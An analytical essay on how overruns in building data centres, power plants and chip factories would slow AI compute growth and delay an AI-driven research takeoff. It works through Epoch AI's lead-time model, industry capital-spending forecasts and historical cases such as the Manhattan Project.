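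The realised trend overstates future growth only if delays start growing faster than they did in the past. If each year's projects are delayed d months more than the previous year's, beyond any lengthening already in the data, systems that would have been nine months apart are 9 × (1 + d/12) months apart. Performance then doubles every 9.75 months if d = 1 and every 12 months if d = 4, instead of every nine. A forecaster who predicts slower growth than the trend therefore needs evidence that delays are growing faster than before, which the average overrun of past projects doesn't provide.

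Pilz and colleagues calculate that if current trends in AI supercomputers continue, the leading system in 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. They think companies can probably get the chips and the money but that power will probably be the main constraint, noting that no industrial site has ever drawn so much. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though this would bias the growth rate only if the missing systems grew at a different pace.

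### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI turned this worry into a numerical prediction in 2025. It argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows how profitable much larger AI systems will be. They will pay for one step, wait to see the returns once the resulting system is in use, and then decide on the next. The time each step takes therefore limits how quickly compute can grow, and larger steps take longer.

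| What a company has to do | Investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

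The lead time rises by four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch rounds this to one extra year per tenfold increase.

These lead times mix past construction times with forecasts and judgement. The range for chip factories draws on the actual average for American fabs between 2010 and 2020 and on the schedule TSMC expected in Arizona. For power plants, Epoch notes that the largest American ones have taken two to six years to build, but chooses two to three because demand from AI may overcome some of the old obstacles. That may be right, but Flyvbjerg allows such adjustments only on hard evidence. If the lead times are too optimistic, correcting them would make the predicted slowdown larger.

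Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected it to reach that amount around 2035.

Five years is a surprisingly long delay. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so the lead time should be only 1.8 years longer by then. The rest comes from repeated waiting. Suppose that each round of investment multiplies compute by 2.2 and at first takes a year. A factor of 2.2 is 0.34 of a tenfold step, so each round takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. After n rounds, the total delay is approximately

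0.34 × n² / 2

It takes 5.3 rounds to multiply compute by 67, which gives a delay of 4.9 years and reproduces Epoch's date.

This result assumes that companies finish one round before they start the next. If they start the next site while the last is still under construction, the waits overlap and the trillion-dollar stock arrives about 1.8 years late, in 2032. Companies clearly do this to some extent. In Epoch's data, the timeline for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana begins in December 2024, ten months before Meta's Prometheus site had any computers running.

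Epoch acknowledges that the argument depends on investors waiting to see returns, and that it would be weaker if those returns could be predicted better. It also says the effect could be half as large, with lead times rising by four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, although earlier in the article it gives the larger figure as one year. At four months, the formula gives a delay of about 1.6 years.

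Paying more might also shorten the waits. Patel and Dean estimate that the three largest makers of gas turbines will earn $100 billion over five years from selling about 100 GW of turbines, while investing roughly $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data centre companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. The companies could afford this because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost. On this view, GATE is partly right to treat a shortage as a matter of price.

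Turbine manufacturers have reason to hesitate before expanding, because a factory takes decades to earn back its cost and they remember the early 2000s, when they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed. Workers may be even harder to find than turbines. The Abilene campus needed more than 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, and at that rate 100 GW would take about 417,000. The United States has 800,000 electricians and eight million construction workers, so hiring that many is possible, but companies would have to draw many of them away from other work.

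### Has the slowdown begun?

The prediction is hard to test so soon. Under the same formula, OpenAI's compute would grow by a factor of 2.0 in the first year instead of 2.2, and outsiders can't estimate a private company's stock of chips precisely enough to tell the difference.

The largest single sites are easier to observe. Epoch finds that the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine months that Pilz and colleagues found for the years before. Growth therefore didn't slow overall, but it may have slowed within the period. The record rose from 80,000 to 300,000 H100 equivalents between August 2024 and June 2025, doubling every 5.4 months, and then to 760,000 by late May 2026, doubling every 8.3 months. But Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million at the start of July, which would shorten the second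 doubling time to about six and a half months. Because one site can change the result this much, the data can't show a change in trend.

The projects now under way give a stronger hint of a slowdown. Epoch projects that the record will reach 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, which implies doubling every ten months from mid-2026. Continued doubling every seven months from the level projected for Colossus 2 would give about 6.5 million. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so an unexpected project is unlikely to reach it by then. The projected dates rest partly on company plans, and any delays would make the slowdown worse.

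Hyperion itself, however, seems to be moving faster than Epoch's argument assumed. The 2025 article gave it as an example of a site with a lead time of four to five years, and expected it to exceed 1.5 GW only in late 2029 or 2030. The newer projection is about two years earlier. Neither the record nor Hyperion's date tests the prediction directly, because the prediction was about a company's total compute, which a company can also increase by opening several medium-sized sites.

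### Factories that build factories

Some takeoff forecasts cover the whole physical economy. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* claims that once AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots, physical output would double roughly every year instead of every few decades. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about a series of articles on the same idea, gives the same rate and says it would hold even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation.

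The estimate uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. These show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery. If labour costs nothing, one can calculate how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. For example, if each dollar's worth of factories and equipment makes 69 cents' worth of new factories and equipment a year, and all of it is immediately used to make more, the total doubles every year.

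The tables record what industries paid, so they already include the costs of past overruns, but a modeller has to add construction times separately. Those times matter a great deal when growth is this fast. In the example above, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 19 if each new factory took a year to build.

Today's record of overruns is a poor guide to how long that construction would take. Forethought's guest expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure, which people or machines could build faster than a plant designed to last for decades. They would also build the same designs many times, which is why solar farms have a good record on overruns. But the first automated factories would be as unfamiliar to their builders as a new type of reactor.

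Both claims describe how fast production could grow if AI could do all the work, but not when that will happen. The buildings that a takeoff needs before then are the ones people plan and build now.

### When software does most of the work

Construction matters least in models where better algorithms drive the takeoff. An improved algorithm works on every existing chip, so nobody has to buy new ones to benefit. In GATE, software efficiency initially improves at 70% a year and chips wear out at 30% a year, so the effective amount of compute would at first double about every 1.7 years even if nobody built anything. The software improvement depends on research spending, which a late data centre doesn't directly reduce.

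*AI 2027* goes much further. In Dean's figures, the leading company's compute roughly doubles during 2027, from the equivalent of 7 million H100s in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. Over the same period, AI research goes from 4 times to 2,000 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Construction can explain very little of that acceleration. If the scenario is too fast, the main reason must be that it overestimates what AI researchers could discover, and data on dams and railways are not evidence about that.

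Construction could still affect such a takeoff by limiting the compute available for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Dean expects compute for these tests to become an increasingly important bottleneck as AI takes over the other work. In his forecast, the company uses only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because additional ones would lack the compute to test their ideas. The share for experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027.

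A company could expand its experiments without new buildings by giving them a larger share of its compute. In Dean's forecast, compute for experiments grows from about 1 million H100 equivalents to 5.25 million over the year. A factor of 2.1 comes from growth in the company's total compute, and a factor of 2.5 comes from the larger share given to experiments. If every data centre due in 2027 were a year late, the company could still multiply its compute for experiments by 2.5, mostly by using less of its compute for training runs and customers. It could also rent or buy capacity from competitors, and Dean already expects the leading company's share of the world's compute to rise from about 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027.

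Reassigning compute gives only a one-time gain, and a company that already devotes 35% of its compute to experiments can't even triple that share. If the takeoff lasted several years, the pace of construction would matter again. Late data centres could also postpone the takeoff without necessarily slowing it once it began. In *AI 2027*, the systems that begin automating research come from training runs in 2026 and early 2027, on clusters that companies had to finish first.

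## How much late construction would delay a takeoff

Suppose companies plan to double the computing capacity in their data centres every 12 months. Each data centre should take two years to build but opens 34% late, the average delay that Atif Ansar gives for the industry. That is 24 × 0.34, or about 8.2 months. A forecast copied from the plans would then show too much capacity at every date. (A forecast extended from a realised trend needs no such correction, because the trend already includes past delays.)

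### A constant delay

Let C(t) be the planned capacity in month t, and T the planned doubling time in months:

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/T)

If everything opens s months late, the capacity in month t is what the companies had planned for month t − s:

C(t − s) = C(t) × 2^(−s/T)

With a constant delay of s = 8.2 months and a planned doubling time of T = 12 months, actual capacity is 62% of the plan at every date. It therefore also doubles every 12 months, but about eight months behind the plan.

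For forecasting the date of a takeoff, the length of the delay matters more than the percentage shortfall, which depends on how fast capacity was supposed to grow. If plans had capacity doubling every seven months, as the record for a single site has done recently, the same delay would leave only 45% of the planned capacity, but each level of capacity would still arrive 8.2 months late.

### A delay that grows

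If data centres take longer and longer to build, the same percentage overrun means a longer delay each year. Suppose a project planned for month p opens s₀ + s′p months late, where s′ is the delay added per month of planned date. It opens in month

t = p + s₀ + s′p = s₀ + (1 + s′)p

In month t, the companies have the capacity they had planned for month p = (t − s₀) / (1 + s′). Each month therefore brings only 1 / (1 + s′) months of planned growth, so the growth rate falls from g to g / (1 + s′) and the doubling time rises from T to T(1 + s′).

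Suppose planned build times start at two years and lengthen by half a year each year. With a 34% overrun, s′ is 0.5 × 0.34, or 0.17, so capacity doubles every 14 months instead of every 12. The table shows the same calculation for schedule overruns of 9%, the average for hospitals, schools and prisons in the Victorian review, and 45%, the average for railways in Flyvbjerg's data.

| Overrun | Delay on a two-year build | Share of planned capacity, constant delay | Doubling time, growing delay | Share of planned capacity after five years, growing delay |
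|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.2 months | 88% | 12.5 months | 76% |
| 34% | 8.2 months | 62% | 14.0 months | 40% |
| 45% | 10.8 months | 54% | 14.7 months | 32% |

Half a year per year is a harsh assumption, since it means that projects due in five years would have planned build times of four and a half years. Epoch AI's rule of one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase in compute is milder. If compute doubles annually, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years, so lead times lengthen by 0.3 years per year. A 34% overrun then raises the doubling time to 13.2 months. (Longer builds also slow growth directly, but the companies' plans already allow for that.)

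Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin seems to be falling further behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. Epoch's September 2026 data shows that the first phase opened in mid-April 2026 and that the site is due to reach 2.3 GW of IT power in May 2028. Epoch's original cost estimate implied about the same size, so the later date probably doesn't reflect a larger design. The delay grows from one month to eight over 18 months of planned dates, so s′ is about 0.4. But Epoch's date for Meta's Hyperion site is still January 2028, as it was in 2025, and Epoch expects one date in five to be wrong by more than six months. Latitude Media reports that Sightline, which tracks late data centres, expects projects due in 2026 to face greater challenges than those due in 2025.

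Epoch's projections of electrical power show a much sharper slowdown. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. When Epoch fitted a line with one bend to both past and projected records, the doubling time rose to about 20 months after the bend. Growing delays could hardly cause this, because s′ would have to be 1. With a 34% overrun, that would require planned build times to lengthen by almost three years every year. The projected dates also leave out most future delays. If the slowdown is real, it must come mainly from what companies plan to build. Epoch considers the five projected records weak evidence that growth will slow at all.

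### From computing capacity to research speed

If researchers can partly make up for a compute shortfall with better ideas or more careful experiments, AI research slows by a smaller percentage than compute falls. Economists describe this with an elasticity e, where research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power e. At an elasticity of 1, halving compute halves research speed, while at 0 compute makes no difference. The values of 0.3 and 0.7 below are illustrations, not estimates.

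| Compute as a share of plan | Research speed if e = 0.3 | Research speed if e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 96% | 92% |
| 62% | 87% | 72% |
| 40% | 76% | 53% |

Now suppose that a takeoff driven by better software starts on schedule and would last one year if compute kept doubling annually as planned. With compute running s years late, it lasts D years. The takeoff needs the same total amount of research in both cases, and adding up research speed over time gives

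2^(eD) = 1 + 2^(es) × (2^e − 1)

The comparison can leave out AI's own contribution to research if that contribution depends only on how much progress researchers have already made. If the data centres are 8.2 months late, the takeoff lasts 13.6 months at the lower elasticity and 15.5 at the higher one, so it finishes only 1.6 or 3.5 months late.

A constant construction delay can't postpone a takeoff by more than its own length. If every cluster opens 8.2 months late, researchers get the hardware forecast for any given date 8.2 months after it, along with anything they have learned in the extra time. The takeoff is delayed by the full 8.2 months if it can't begin until a company has trained a system on a cluster of a certain size. Once that cluster opens, compute grows exactly as it would have after an earlier start, so the takeoff itself is no slower. Adding a further delay for slower research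 would count the same missing hardware twice.

If delays grow as in the table, the limit grows too. With a 34% overrun, capacity planned for five years from now would arrive about 18 months late, and a takeoff that depended on it could be delayed by the same amount.

### From one project to the whole industry

Combining many projects reduces the effect of luck but not of bias. Suppose 100 equal projects are 8.2 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months. If their delays are independent, the standard deviation of the group's average delay is only 0.8 months. A forecaster can then predict that average accurately, but it is still 8.2 months.

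Delays with a common cause don't average out in the same way. If σ is the standard deviation for one project, n the number of projects and ρ the correlation between the delays of any two, then

standard deviation of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is 4.1 months for 100 projects and 4.0 months for 1,000. A larger industry is hardly more predictable because a transformer shortage, or a new chip that needs different cooling, can delay hundreds of sites at once.

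Uneven delays reduce capacity less than uniform ones with the same average. If half the projects open on time and the other half open 16.3 months late, the average delay is still about 8.2 months, but total capacity is 69% of the plan instead of 62%. A site that is twice as late loses less than twice as much capacity, because the early months of delay remove more capacity than the later ones.

When a building is late, companies can also install its chips elsewhere. Total compute depends on whichever is scarcer, chips or buildings with power. Suppose a company plans ten sites for 100,000 chips each, and one site is late. If it has received only 900,000 chips, it can still run them all at the other nine sites. If it has all one million and can fit 5% more into each of those nine, it can run 945,000, so losing a tenth of its space reduces its planned compute by only 5.5%. But a building designed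 for one kind of chip may lack the cooling or power for another.

Meta found another way to run chips before their building was ready. In spring 2025, it began installing them in large fabric tents, before the permanent walls were finished, according to *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review by the satellite monitoring company SynMax.

Delayed spending is a smaller share of a larger total, as Microsoft's accounts show. In July 2026, the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capital spending in the next quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion, about 10% less (Martin, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Microsoft also cut its forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, or 3%, because some of the computing capacity it is renting from other companies is now expected later than planned (Mint, *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*).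 The combined forecast for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft changed by less than 1%, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That change was small partly because Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

### Forecasts of the total

Forecasts of the industry's total spending have recently been too low. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), analysts expected the largest cloud companies to increase capital spending by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, but it rose by over 50% each year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. If the two firms count roughly the same companies, spending was about 30% above the forecast in 2024 and 44% above it in 2025.

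The forecasts for 2026 were also too low. In December 2025, analysts expected spending of $527 billion. By October 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies alone had spent more than $515 billion in nine months. Goldman Sachs later put the analysts' forecast for the year at about $800 billion, though perhaps for a different group of companies.

Spending can also exceed the forecast without adding capacity, if data centres cost more than planned. Gigawatts of new capacity would be a better test, but the published counts disagree too much to score a forecast. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW in 2025, according to Axios, while SynMax gives about 11 GW for the United States alone. SynMax may be including capacity that was scheduled for 2025 but didn't open, or the two firms may be measuring power differently.

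According to SynMax, developers claimed that nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW between them, would open in 2026. But in April, SynMax thought only about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely. That would be slightly less than its figure for 2025, whereas Sightline expected 2026 to set a record.

Forecasts of total capacity can be too low even when individual plans are optimistic, because a forecaster can't count projects that nobody has announced yet. Suppose that in 2024 an analyst adds up every project with an opening date and gets 5 GW for 2025 and 10 GW for 2026. If 30% of each year's capacity slips into the next year, 7 GW of the 2026 projects open on time and 1.5 GW arrives late from 2025, for a total of 8.5 GW. If companies start another 4 GW after the analyst's count and open it in 2026, the total rises to 12.5 GW. The analyst's forecast of 10 GW was then 20% too low, even though 30%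 of the listed capacity was late.

Official projections of solar power had a similar problem. In 2010, the main scenario of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed the world reaching about 180 GW of solar panels in 2024. The world actually reached that amount around the start of 2015. The agency says its scenarios show the consequences of particular policies and aren't forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts. The main error was to underestimate how many solar farms people would decide to build. Punctual construction may also have helped the world get there early, since solar farms have the best record of any project type for finishing on time.

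Analysts' current AI forecasts have a similar shape to those solar projections. Vanguard's figures show spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that is right, capacity will not keep doubling every year unless chips become much cheaper. Analysts have been too cautious for three years running, but they could still be right about 2028. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs calculated that spending of $700 billion in 2026 would match, as a share of the economy, the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom, which ended in a crash. The four companies now expect to spend more than $700 billion.

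### Could AI speed up construction?

AI might shorten construction enough to cancel the delays. For a project that would run 34% over schedule to finish on time, AI would have to cut its actual duration by about a quarter (0.34 / 1.34). If design, scheduling and paperwork take up a quarter of a 32-month build and AI halves the time they need, that saves four months, about half the overrun. Saving the rest would require faster work on site, and probably robots. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities but calls them "very speculative".

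If AI did remove the delay, capacity would grow faster than planned until it caught up with the plan. If the delay shrinks steadily from 8.2 months to zero over two years of planned dates, s′ is −0.34, and capacity doubles about every eight months during the roughly 16 months it takes to catch up.

AI that could speed up construction wouldn't exist until a takeoff began, so it couldn't bring the start forward. It would first help buildings already under construction. If a site has 12 months of work left and AI makes the builders a third faster, it opens three months sooner. At that pace, a new data centre that normally takes two years would take 18 months, so it would open after a one-year takeoff had ended. Faster construction could matter much more in a takeoff lasting several years.

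Builders may already be getting faster without much help from AI. SynMax found that the median build time for 138 projects scheduled for 2025 was five months shorter than before. It attributes the improvement to standard designs, temporary structures and better control of supplies. If planners were still using the old build times, a five-month improvement would offset more than half of an 8.2-month delay. But SynMax sells construction forecasts and doesn't publish the build times behind its figure. The figure also covers only projects that broke ground. Meta built the fastest site in the data using tents, but its 11 projects were slower overall than the industry average.

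### Would urgency be enough?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of urgent construction. President Roosevelt approved the full programme in December 1942. Work on the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, began in the autumn of 1943, and the reactor started up in September 1944, 21 months after Roosevelt's approval. The first bomb test followed in July 1945.

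This speed was expensive. The report that Roosevelt approved listed about $500 million of spending, and the programme cost about $2 billion, though the report may not have been meant as a full budget, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of the overrun. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so the government paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, builders started on a huge uranium enrichment plant before engineers had a working version of the filters it depended on, and the plant began operating only in early 1945.

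Spare capacity in the Hanford reactor's design also prevented a delay that might have lasted many months. Soon after the reactor started, it shut down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The engineers had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading the extra channels solved the problem.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can build an unfamiliar kind of plant very quickly if it is willing to pay several times over, but weaker evidence that AI companies could build much faster than they do now. The three gigawatt-scale sites that can be dated from land clearing took about 15 to 29 months, so the industry is already close to Hanford's pace, though its buildings are easier to construct. The industry is also spending a larger share of national income. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output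 in its most expensive year. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A wartime government can also give one programme first claim on steel, copper and workers. That works less well for a whole industry, because its companies want the same electricians and transformers. Money alone can't remove some obstacles. When Oracle couldn't get permits for gas turbines at its New Mexico campus in time, it applied to use fuel cells instead, as Knuhtsen and colleagues report. The fuel cells also needed gas from the blocked pipeline. An emergency law could have settled the pipeline's route in weeks, but no government has yet passed one for data centres.
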